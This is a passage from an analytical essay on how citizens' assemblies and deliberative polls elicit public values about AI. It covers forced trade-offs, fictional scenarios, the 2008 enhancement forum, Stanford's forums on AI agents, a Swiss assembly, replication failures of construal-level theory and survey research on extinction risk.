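The budget figures come from a version of the experiment that used only Google's models to represent people. The scales differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. But more than two-thirds of the simulated people found their favourite rule in a policy they had no part in writing, which suggests that the rules were fairly generic. In the budget experiment, even a simulated person's own group put, on average, about a quarter of the money somewhere other than where that person wanted it.

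### What a forced trade-off reveals

Suppose one Brussels resident cares three times as much about keeping frail people warm as about keeping medical records private, and a neighbour has the opposite priorities. Both would agree that the system must protect vulnerable people and respect privacy. Their agreement shows only that each gives some weight to both values.

Now ask each of them to divide 100 points between the two goals. Call the weights they give to warmth and privacy w₁ and w₂. If each extra point does less good than the one before, in the way that a logarithm flattens out, the best number of points to give to warmth is:

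100 × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

The first resident gives warmth 75 points and the neighbour gives it 25. Their answers now show a disagreement that the joint statement hid, and how large it is.

The same calculation shows that budget shares can be a misleading measure of people's values, because they also depend on what people think the money will buy. If every point did as much good as the last, both residents should put all 100 points on their favourite goal, even though their values had not changed. And someone who cares deeply about privacy would give it nothing if they thought the money would be wasted. Organisers can reduce this problem by saying what each sum would achieve, or by asking about a more concrete exchange, such as how many more households should lose power for an hour to keep the software from reading medical records.

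Some forced trade-offs are also artificial. Anthis and colleagues' four priorities for the economy included higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. Such taxes could pay for a basic income, but anyone who wanted both had to divide their money between them. The researchers also worded the priorities so that the simulated people would spread their money fairly evenly. This was useful for studying how agents bargain, but it means that the amount of disagreement was partly a result of the wording.

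Two ways of forcing the same trade-off can produce opposite answers, as they did in the road safety study that Slovic describes. Organisers should therefore ask for a trade-off in at least two ways, and be cautious if people's priorities change from one to the other.

People may also reject the choice they are given. In one exercise, the Brussels jurors had to decide which of two types of fictional household should keep its electricity. They knew very little about either, and the hypothetical task became emotional. They argued about solidarity, vulnerability and fairness, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded from the discussion that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve. That opinion is more definite than any of the seven principles. If the jurors had been able to answer "neither, because a person should decide", the organisers could have counted how many held that view.

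### How much simulated people can show

The DeepMind experiment is weak evidence about how real people respond to open questions. Anthis and colleagues say they did not intend the simulations to forecast human behaviour accurately. Language models wrote the policies and simulated the people who rated them. In earlier research they cite, AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's default positions during a debate. The quick agreement may therefore have come more from the models than from the task. The researchers also changed the subject when they changed the task, from rules for swarms to topics such as privacy and education, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the format.

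In a later test of budgets, 746 Americans discussed a topic with four AI agents, sent an AI representative to a discussion, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after the direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending a representative. Some of this change must be noise, because people who divide 100 points twice rarely give the same numbers, and differences in either direction count as change. Without a group that simply answered twice, nobody can tell how much of the change was real.

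None of these people drafted open-ended rules, so the experiment can't show whether humans would have agreed as readily as the simulated people did. Researchers could easily test this by asking people to endorse or reject a set of principles and then to divide a budget between them. If those who endorsed every principle divided the money very differently from one another, they had agreed on the principles despite real differences in their values.

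### Which design choices have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for the effect of a trade-off question's form, since experiments with real people show that changing the form can reverse the answer. There is a good theoretical argument that trade-offs work better than open statements, and the Brussels and openness exercises are consistent with it, but the only experimental support comes from simulated people.

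Organisers who discourage a question will obviously learn little about it. It is much less clear how much they must do to get participants to discuss it again. One line on a worksheet may be too little. *Particip-AI* offers a more thorough approach, but has only correlations to support it. The organisers of the openness workshop did not run a second workshop that sought consensus to see what that approach would have missed.

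Most of the other choices rest on practitioners' judgement, including having participants write their own stories, illustrating those stories with AI, inventing characters like Rajiv, handing out risk cards and asking industry to review the results. None of these organisers compared groups with and without these features, but the democratic argument for letting people write their own scenarios does not depend on such a comparison.

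The opening question would be a good one to test first, because everything participants write afterwards builds on it. Researchers could randomly give half the groups a question about a world where every pupil has an AI tutor, and ask the other half what schools should be like in ten years. They could then count how many groups in each half included AI in the school they wanted, and record what they would give up to pay for it.

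## What deliberation adds to a scenario

Defenders of scenarios accept that a story can sway a lone reader towards an answer. But members of a mini-public also read a balanced briefing, question experts and argue with each other, and defenders expect this to correct the story's influence. Critics expect that people who have all read the same story will push each other further in the direction it favours.

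Both are possible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a scenario about AI agents in a benefits office rests on a mistake, and one reader in ten notices it. The chance that at least one member of a nine-person group notices is:

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

Most groups would therefore hear the objection, although nine in ten people reading alone would miss the mistake. But Green and Brock found that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in a story. If a more gripping version of the scenario left only one reader in 20 noticing the mistake, 37 per cent of groups would include someone who could point it out.

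Suppose that 40 per cent of people who read a plain version support a strict licensing law, and 60 per cent of those who read a vivid one do. If each version's readers were then divided at random into groups of nine, and everyone adopted their group's majority view, about 27 per cent of the plain version's readers and 73 per cent of the vivid version's readers would support the law. The gap would grow from 20 points to 47 even if nobody heard a new argument.

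### A forum that used scenes from the future

The best precedent is about human enhancement, not AI. In March 2008, researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University held a month-long forum on technologies that might one day improve people's bodies and minds. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six sites across the United States spent two weekends in local discussion. Between the weekends, they met online for nine two-hour sessions, some with experts. The participants at each site then wrote recommendations they could all accept.

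The participants' 61-page briefing included six fictional scenes, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility. Several were written like advertisements. In one, a brain chip feeds its owner information overnight, but the owner can no longer sleep without a magnetic cage around their head. In another, a company offers to track people through the DNA in sewage. In a third, a prison has no bars because its inmates carry injected drugs that a radio signal releases if they cross a boundary, and the final dose is fatal.

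Participants filled in a questionnaire before their first meeting and another after writing their recommendations. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports their views on five possible applications:

| Application | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that can zoom in and magnify | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
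| Brain enhancements that supply information during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs that prevent prison escapes | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

The share of participants who were worried about these technologies rose from 65 to 80 per cent, while 98 per cent were hopeful both before and after. Support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale.

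An organiser could have used the same forum to announce either growing enthusiasm or growing doubt, depending on which figures they cited. On one question, the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would outweigh the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. On another, which included a "no opinion" option, the share who expected greater benefits doubled from 23 to 46 per cent, while the share choosing "no opinion" fell from 55 to 3 per cent. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting greater benefits fell from about 51 to 47 per cent, and the share expecting greater risks rose from 13 to 29 per cent.

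The forum had no control group, and Cobb calls its design quasi-experimental. Participants had a month to read the news and talk to their families, and some may already have read the scenes when they answered the first questionnaire. They were also volunteers, and only 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent of the country. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the scenes and how much from the rest of the briefing, the experts or the discussion.

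The largest fall in support, 20 points, was for implants that connect two brains, which none of the six scenes described. The scene about the brain chip may have made people wary of all brain implants, but clearly not every change in opinion came from a scene about that particular technology. The participants' final views also resembled those in representative polls, where Americans who had never seen the scenes supported enhancements only when they were closely tied to health. The scenes therefore probably didn't create the value behind those views.

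Cobb also looked for signs that groups had exaggerated the views they started with. At all six sites, the average participant was initially not very worried, so groups that amplified their starting views should have ended up even less worried. Worry fell only in Wisconsin, by a tiny amount. It stayed the same at one site and rose at the other four.

This is reassuring about one kind of group pressure, but critics of scenarios are concerned about another. All six groups had read the same unsettling scenes, and worry grew at most sites, as one would expect if discussion had strengthened the scenes' effect. Some of the averages also come from very few people. The largest rise in worry, in California, is based on three participants who answered both times.

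Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but Cobb found that their scores did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. He suggests that the facts he tested may have had no logical bearing on the policy questions. This is plausible, since knowing the definition of nanotechnology gives nobody a reason to oppose bionic eyes. It would have been more useful to test whether participants knew which parts of the scenes already existed.

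### Deliberation about AI that exists or is close

A deliberative poll in Norway moved opinion the other way. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people to deliberate about using AI in government decisions about where to settle refugees, how to run a welfare-to-work programme, and whether to grant parole. Compared with a control group, participants became more supportive overall after learning about the three cases. Many still had serious concerns, which varied with party and social background, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the project page of NORCE, the research centre that led the study.

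These use cases required much less imagination than the American scenes did. Participants considered whether software should help with a decision that officials already make, and did not have to picture a changed society. The study had a control group, so it is also better evidence that the event itself changed people's views. It is weaker evidence that knowledge caused the change, because participants gained the knowledge and discussed the cases at the same event.

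*Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, Shipman's press release about the 2008 forum, attributed the participants' growing worry to education. Together, the two headline findings would mean that education makes people both more and less favourable to new technology. The two are compatible, since a person can have good reasons to accept software that advises a parole board and reject a chip in their own head. Organisers therefore can't treat a rise or fall in support as a sign that deliberation has worked.

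Views of AI also became more positive at a forum on chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in 2023. The forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group in each country, according to CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. The change in views was especially notable among people who had known little about AI. Such people were also the most easily influenced in the experiments on individual readers and writers.

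Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum looked slightly further ahead, to AI agents that act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about what these agents should be allowed to do. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

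Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing, and to make clear that they were not human.

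Neither summary gives the size of any change or mentions a control group. The finding about safeguards would be hard to interpret even with exact figures, because an agent that pays a bill by itself and one that prepares the payment for approval are different products. Someone who rejects the first and accepts the second may not have changed their mind. Discussion might still have helped by leading people to think of the second product.

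The companies' public responses were mostly approving. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results showed the importance of areas the company was already working on. Meta called public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Neither company named a product or policy it had changed because of the forum.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that more companies would join a 2026 forum with a broader scope. The lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, still listed only the 2025 round. A second round would be most informative if it repeated some of the original questions. People who wanted to approve an AI agent's every action in 2025 may feel differently after using agents for a year, and comparing the answers would show how much of their caution came from unfamiliarity with the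 technology.

Stanford also ran a national poll in October 2025 that could serve as a present-day comparison. Participants discussed Colorado's AI law, which covered software that helps make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67.

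If deliberation changes opinions about existing software as much as it changes opinions about future agents, speculation is probably not the main reason people change their minds. Stanford's overview of the Colorado poll gives no figures for changes in opinion, but the sample sizes limit what such a comparison could show. The smallest effect that a simple comparison of final answers could reliably detect is roughly:

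- national sample: 2.8 × √(1/202 + 1/273) ≈ 0.26 standard deviations
- Colorado sample: 2.8 × √(1/52 + 1/67) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

Using each person's earlier answers would make the comparison more precise. But the forum and the poll differed in their participants, questions and briefing papers as well as in how far they looked ahead, so a difference between their results could have several explanations. The present-day subject also soon changed. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature voted to repeal large parts of the state's AI law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

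### An assembly without a scenario

A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland offers a different comparison, because its programme apparently contained no scenarios. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held the assembly with the University of Geneva over four days in November 2025. The assembly's 40 members produced 20 proposals.

Of the 734 people surveyed before the assembly, 63 per cent said they were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the assembly's five issues were mainly about other things: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI output, and responsible use, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

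On the first day, a professor explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. On the second day, experts gave more presentations, on the transition linked to AI, and participants then began to list issues. Speakers may have mentioned the distant future in passing, but the detailed account of the four days includes no exercise in which participants explored a distant future.

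It is tempting to conclude that the members overlooked uncontrollable AI because nobody gave them a story about it. The survey suggests some caution. Respondents rated each concern separately, and more of them were worried about malicious uses (81 per cent), about telling real information from fake (77 per cent) and about privacy (65 per cent). They could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got 21.3 per cent of all the choices, and protecting privacy got 36.4 per cent, which corresponds to 68 per cent of respondents. The share of respondents who chose to prevent uncontrolled AI was therefore about:

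68 × (21.3 / 36.4) ≈ 40 per cent

That is well below 63 per cent, but still a lot of people. The members were also a different group from the respondents, since the organisers drew them from the 177 who had volunteered for all four days. They also had to write proposals for Swiss society and politicians, who can pay for retraining more easily than they can control a model built in California. The members started with eight groups of issues, merged some and dropped one as a separate theme. The final report does not name the dropped group, so it could have been about powerful AI.

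The concern returned in the preamble, which grew out of members' spontaneous remarks at the end. Members did not want AI to make decisions in their place and called for limits on its autonomy, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They also rejected an "all-AI" world, a simple picture of the future that they seem to have come up with themselves. But they did not specify in any of the 20 proposals which decisions AI should never make. A scenario in which software runs a hospital's admissions might have led them to be more specific, although it might also have made hospitals seem more important than other places.

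In a final questionnaire, 39 members reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. The report mentions no control group. The organiser was an AI research centre, though members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. If views can change this way without a scenario, a similar change at an event that uses one is not evidence that the scenario caused it.

### How opinions move within groups

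An average can also hide what happens inside a group. Imagine four people who rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10, before and after a discussion:

| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves together | After, if people reconsider separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The average rises by two points in both cases, but only in the last column does the order of the four people change. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured such changes with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

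τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If everyone moves together, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. In the last column, four pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

The order of participants' opinions changed more among the deliberators than in the control groups on 93 per cent of the opinion questions at the 2023 chatbot forum, and on 97 per cent at a 2022 forum on the metaverse. So deliberation did more than push everyone in the same direction. Opinions in the control groups also moved closer together, although their members had only answered the questionnaire twice. Without a control group, organisers could easily mistake this convergence for agreement reached through discussion.

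The results count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which a briefing or story moves everyone equally. But a scenario that mainly influences newcomers would also change the order, because it would move some people far more than others. Neither forum compared different scenarios, so the results can't show what happened to a scenario's influence.

Goyal and colleagues also analysed 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions of political, climate and economic reforms in the United States in 2021. The more support members of a group expressed for a proposal, the further the group's opinion tended to move towards it. The link also held for people who had said nothing on the subject, though it was slightly weaker. It was stronger when speakers justified their views, but new arguments had no similar effect.

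The finding about justification gives defenders only limited support, because the researchers counted examples and anecdotes as justification. A vivid scenario gives everyone in a group the same anecdote to repeat, so a group could score well for the quality of its reasons while reinforcing the story it had just read. The study also had no control group, so the statements may only have shown where opinion was already heading.

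Research on other subjects is also inconclusive. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on whether deliberation increases polarisation. Roughly half of the papers reported an increase and half a decrease.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether discussion weakens or strengthens a scenario's influence, researchers would have to vary both the scenario and whether people discuss it. They could randomly give people a vivid scenario or a plain one with the same facts. A random half of each version's readers would then discuss it in groups, while the others spent the same time reading and thinking alone. Everyone would get the same balanced briefing and answer the same questions in private at the end.

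These invented figures show the percentage of people who support a strict licensing law, with three possible results for discussion:

| | Plain scenario | Vivid scenario | Scenario effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Discussion, first possible result | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| Discussion, second possible result | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Discussion, third possible result | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

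The quantity of interest is the scenario effect with discussion minus the scenario effect without it:

(54 − 46) − (60 − 40) = −12

(65 − 35) − (60 − 40) = +10

(75 − 55) − (60 − 40) = 0

A fall from 20 points to 8 would favour the defenders, because discussion would have removed more than half of the vivid story's influence. A rise to 30 would favour the critics. In groups of nine, such a rise would happen if just three people in eight adopted their group's majority view and the rest kept their own.

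If the effect stayed at 20 points, discussion would have raised support by 15 points without reducing the scenario's influence. An organiser who tested only the vivid scenario, with discussion, would see opinions change and participants leave satisfied, but couldn't tell from those results that a plainer story would have produced much less support for the law.

If the scenario effect shrinks after discussion, researchers should still check why. For example, if discussion pushed support to 95 per cent among readers of both versions, the gap would disappear because hardly anyone was left to persuade. Researchers should also put one known mistake in both versions and record which groups find it. If the effect shrinks mainly in the groups that find it, the defenders' explanation is probably right.

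In the basic design, everyone in a group should have read the same version, because otherwise those who had read the vivid story would pass it on to those who had read the plain one. Organisers who like contrasting scenarios might want to mix the groups on purpose, and could add this as a separate condition to see whether mixed groups correct the story better.

None of the deliberations described here had this design, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI scenarios. The closest is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment with 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, participants reflected with an AI system's help, reflected without it, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers measured participants' views after this activity and again after the discussion. Researchers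 could adapt the design by replacing the reflection with a plain or vivid scenario, but they would also need participants who did not discuss the policy, because every group in this experiment did.

The full experiment would have to be large. Detecting a 10-point change in the scenario effect, with an 80 per cent chance of success, takes roughly this many people in each of the four conditions:

(2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

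People who have talked to each other tend to give similar answers, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten strangers. If the correlation between answers within a group of ten is 0.1, the two discussion conditions need 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 times as many people, or about 1,490 each. The total is then about 4,550.

Testing how a scenario's vividness affects deliberation would take far more participants than any citizens' assembly has, but the 2022 metaverse forum had more than 6,300. Stanford's online platform already assigns people to small groups at random and moderates the discussions automatically. At the next large forum, the organisers could give half the groups a vivid scenario and half a plain one, and divide the control group the same way.

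## Whether values stated about distant futures last and carry over to real choices

Even a very large experiment on scenarios would normally record people's answers at the end of the event. A minister who reads the results may not have to act on them for ten years. By then the imagined AI system could exist, and the people who discussed it could have changed their views.

### Whether people judge distant events more strictly

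According to construal-level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, which is one reason to expect the values they state about a distant future to change as it gets closer. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) applied the theory to morality in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, where they argued that people judge a distant act mainly by principle and a near one partly by its circumstances.

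In one story used by Eyal and colleagues, a brother and sister have sex, but only once and with birth control. Under the theory, people who imagined this happening next year should condemn it more than people who imagined it happening tomorrow, because the principle against incest should outweigh the mitigating details when the event is further off. Eyal and colleagues reported four studies that supported the theory, including one in which people admired good deeds more when the deeds were more distant in time.

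If the theory is right, members of an assembly that discusses AI nurses in 2045 might reject them on principle but accept them next month if their own hospital was short of staff. A minister who wrote the first answer into law would then be enforcing a rule that the members no longer wanted.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated the work with students in Belgrade. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), 116 students gave the offensive acts an average of −2.32 when they were a year away and −2.44 when they were a day away. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Timing also made no clear difference to how students judged good deeds.

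Žeželj and Jokić did reproduce the effect of social distance. Students who judged the acts from another person's point of view rated their wrongness 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for those who judged from their own. This may have little to do with abstract thinking, since people could be more lenient when they imagine themselves in the situation.

Experiments that tried to change how abstractly people think have also contradicted the theory. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found that concrete thinking made moral judgements more extreme. Žeželj and Jokić got the same result with 48 students, who spent a few minutes considering either how to stay healthy, which encourages concrete thinking, or why to stay healthy, which encourages abstract thinking.

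### The multi-laboratory test

These were fairly small studies about morality. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic claim that distance makes people think abstractly, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories. One of their four experiments repeated a 1998 study of only 32 participants. People imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house".

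People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions, and those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference was 0.08 SD, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space and likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but only because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer and participants chose nicer descriptions for people like themselves.

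Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive, some translations lost the intended meaning, and the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new experiment in which time did have an effect. Some of their criticism is reasonable, since about 17 per cent of participants could not correctly recall what they had been told to imagine. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded these participants, the estimated effect of time was still 0.08 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

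Poor translations also can't explain why so many other studies have failed to replicate. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes a project that repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, and 19 of them failed to replicate.

Even if an effect of 0.08 SD carried over fully from abstract thinking to moral judgement, it would raise support for banning AI nurses only from 50 to about 53 per cent, which would matter little to a minister. However, the experiments compared tomorrow with next year, but a scenario may be set 20 years ahead. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, which covered a longer period, people's policy preferences were much the same whether AI was due to replace workers in 2026 or 2060.

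The result about point of view has better support and is easy for organisers to use. They could ask participants what a hospital should do for a patient, then what they would want as the patient. If someone would forbid AI nurses for others but accept one for themselves, the organisers should find out why before they report either answer.

### How a better future changes judgements about extinction

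The content of an imagined future can affect people's judgements far more than its date. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, demonstrated this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone.

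Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the latter thinks extinction is uniquely bad, since the last 20 per cent of deaths matter more to them than the first 80 per cent.

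The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that left people sterile but alive. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from B but would have no future after C. In the most optimistic version, surviving humans would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who considered extinction uniquely bad.

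| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% (not significant) | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These percentages exclude everyone who did not rank A best and C worst, up to a third of a group. This could have made the groups less comparable. But if everyone excluded from the British sample were counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the figures would still be 19 per cent for the basic question, 39 per cent for the reminder and 67 per cent for the good future.

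### Distortion or a neglected consideration

A critic of scenarios could object that a few sentences about a happy future reversed the majority view on a major moral question. A supporter could answer that the future is relevant to how bad extinction would be, and that most people had forgotten to consider the future until the researchers mentioned it.

Some simple algebra helps to separate these readings. Let H be the immediate harm if everyone dies, and F the value of the future that humanity would lose. If the immediate harm is proportional to the number of deaths, and humanity fully recovers from B, then:

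- the difference between A and B is 0.8H
- the difference between B and C is 0.2H + F.

The second difference is greater when F > 0.6H. Someone who expects a short or miserable future might put F at 0.3H and say that the first difference is greater. If they learn that the future will be long and wonderful, they might raise F to 2H and give the opposite answer, even though their values haven't changed.

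Answers about the very good future are therefore conditional, and it is legitimate to use them as long as the condition is kept. A government could cite the 67 per cent of Americans as support for spending more on preventing extinction only if it also expected a world without crime or sadness. In another of the researchers' surveys, Americans on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

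The reminder is harder to interpret because it contained much less detail about what the future would be like, yet it more than doubled the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think people often fail to consider the long-term consequences, so people's answers to the basic question may not reflect their considered views.

There is some evidence that people who reflect more are more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to hold this view. So were people committed to reducing the risk of extinction, 24 of 28 of whom expressed it when asked the basic question. They have presumably thought about the subject a great deal, but they may also have joined the cause because they already held this view.

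The reminder was also one-sided. It put the long-term consequences in bold type and did not ask anyone to think about what it would be like for billions of people to die. A fairer test would remind some people of the future, some of the victims, and some of both. If people reminded of both mostly agreed with those reminded only of the future, the original reminder would seem to have corrected an oversight. If their answers depended on which reminder came last, it would seem more likely to have steered people toward an answer.

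An assembly about superintelligence could use the same approach. Members could say how much risk they would accept if AI led to a future much like the present, and how much if it led to a far better one. A minister would then know which answers depended on the promise of a far better future.

### Saying and choosing

People can tell a researcher that extinction would be uniquely bad without giving anything up. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would do in an imagined choice and what they do in a real one. People typically offer more money for a good cause in a survey than they give when asked to pay. They may want to seem generous, or may not have thought about what else they need the money for.

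With AI, the bias could also go in the opposite direction. A patient may tell an assembly that they would never accept a diagnosis from software, then gladly accept one when the alternative is a three-month wait for a doctor. A minister could not correct for both kinds of error by applying a standard discount.

People's stated views about extinction can conflict even when they face no real choice. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

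The first group also estimated how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answers were 5 and 30 per cent. For 71 per cent of people, their own estimate was below their own threshold. If everyone answered all the questions, then at least this many contradicted themselves:

63 + 71 − 100 = 34 per cent

At least a third of the group said both that preventing extinction should be the top priority and that extinction was too unlikely to justify that priority.

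Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's thresholds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when people divided limited resources between extinction and current problems, their priorities hardly changed.

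When organisers ask an assembly to set a threshold for acceptable risk, the members might sincerely agree on a figure unrelated to what they would give up to meet it.

None of these people faced a real choice, so the results don't measure hypothetical bias. For a technology that partly exists, organisers could measure it with a trial. Suppose 70 per cent of an assembly say that benefit claimants should always have a human caseworker. The benefits office could let a few hundred claimants choose between an answer from software today and one from a human in three weeks, with a right of appeal either way. If most chose the software, the assembly would have a reason to reconsider. It might still insist on human caseworkers, for example because people who urgently need money can't wait three weeks.

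### When a technology changes people's values

No trial can show what people will value after living with a technology for 20 years. The standard example of a technology changing values is the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. Before then, sex outside marriage carried a much higher risk of pregnancy, and many people gave that risk as a reason to condemn it. Reliable contraception that women controlled weakened this reason, and attitudes to sex before marriage became much more permissive over the following decades. Changes in women's education and work, religion and the law also contributed.

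If an assembly in 1955 had been asked to decide whether unmarried women should be able to use a contraceptive pill, its members might well have said no, even after careful discussion and with accurate information about how the pill would work. Many of their grandchildren would have found that answer absurd.

The change has two possible explanations. Some people may have cared all along about children being born to parents who could not support them, and the pill gave them less reason to worry about sex outside marriage. Others may have thought that sex belonged in marriage whatever the consequences, and later they or their children stopped thinking so. Only the second is a change in basic values. An assembly in 1955 could have anticipated the first by asking its members whether they would still object to sex outside marriage if there were no risk of pregnancy.

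Suppose two members of a deliberating group oppose AI carers for old people. One objects because today's systems make mistakes, a reason that better systems would remove. The other thinks old people deserve another human's attention, which would apply however good the systems became. The first answer should be treated as temporary. The second may last longer, although people who grow up with AI carers could come to disagree with it.

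Writers of techno-moral scenarios try to prepare participants for changes in values by including them in the story. But even with a correct forecast of future values, a minister would still have to decide whose values to follow. If people in 2050 are content with AI carers, they may have learned something about these carers, or they may have got used to going without human carers because most families can no longer afford them. The second would be a poor reason to ignore what people want now. The minister can follow present values when a decision is easy to reverse, and ask the public again later. If a decision is hard to reverse, the possible change in values is a reason to keep the choice open for the people who will live with it.

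### What deliberators thought months later

People can also return to their earlier values much sooner, without any change in technology. After the America in One Room weekend in Dallas, Republican support for reducing the number of refugees resettling in the United States fell from 66 to 34 per cent, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83 to 59 per cent. Most of these shifts later faded, as did most of the participants' new warmth towards the other party.

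Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in voting intentions was 28.2 points among people who had deliberated and 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to lasting political engagement, which they think deliberation prompted. PolicyEd reports that participants who started with little interest or knowledge were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote and to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

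This is some of the best evidence that deliberation can carry over to a real choice. But most of the policy views people formed in Dallas had already faded, so it is not evidence that they acted on those views.

Knowledge may last longer than opinions. In a Danish deliberative poll on joining the single European currency, participants learned arguments they disagreed with as well as ones they agreed with, and still knew them three months later, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. At least a fifth changed their minds more than once during the process, so the result might have been different if the poll had ended at another time.

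### Following up polls on AI

Researchers do not seem to have published a follow-up to any deliberative poll mainly about AI. For instance, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's overview of its October 2025 poll on AI policy mentions no later survey.

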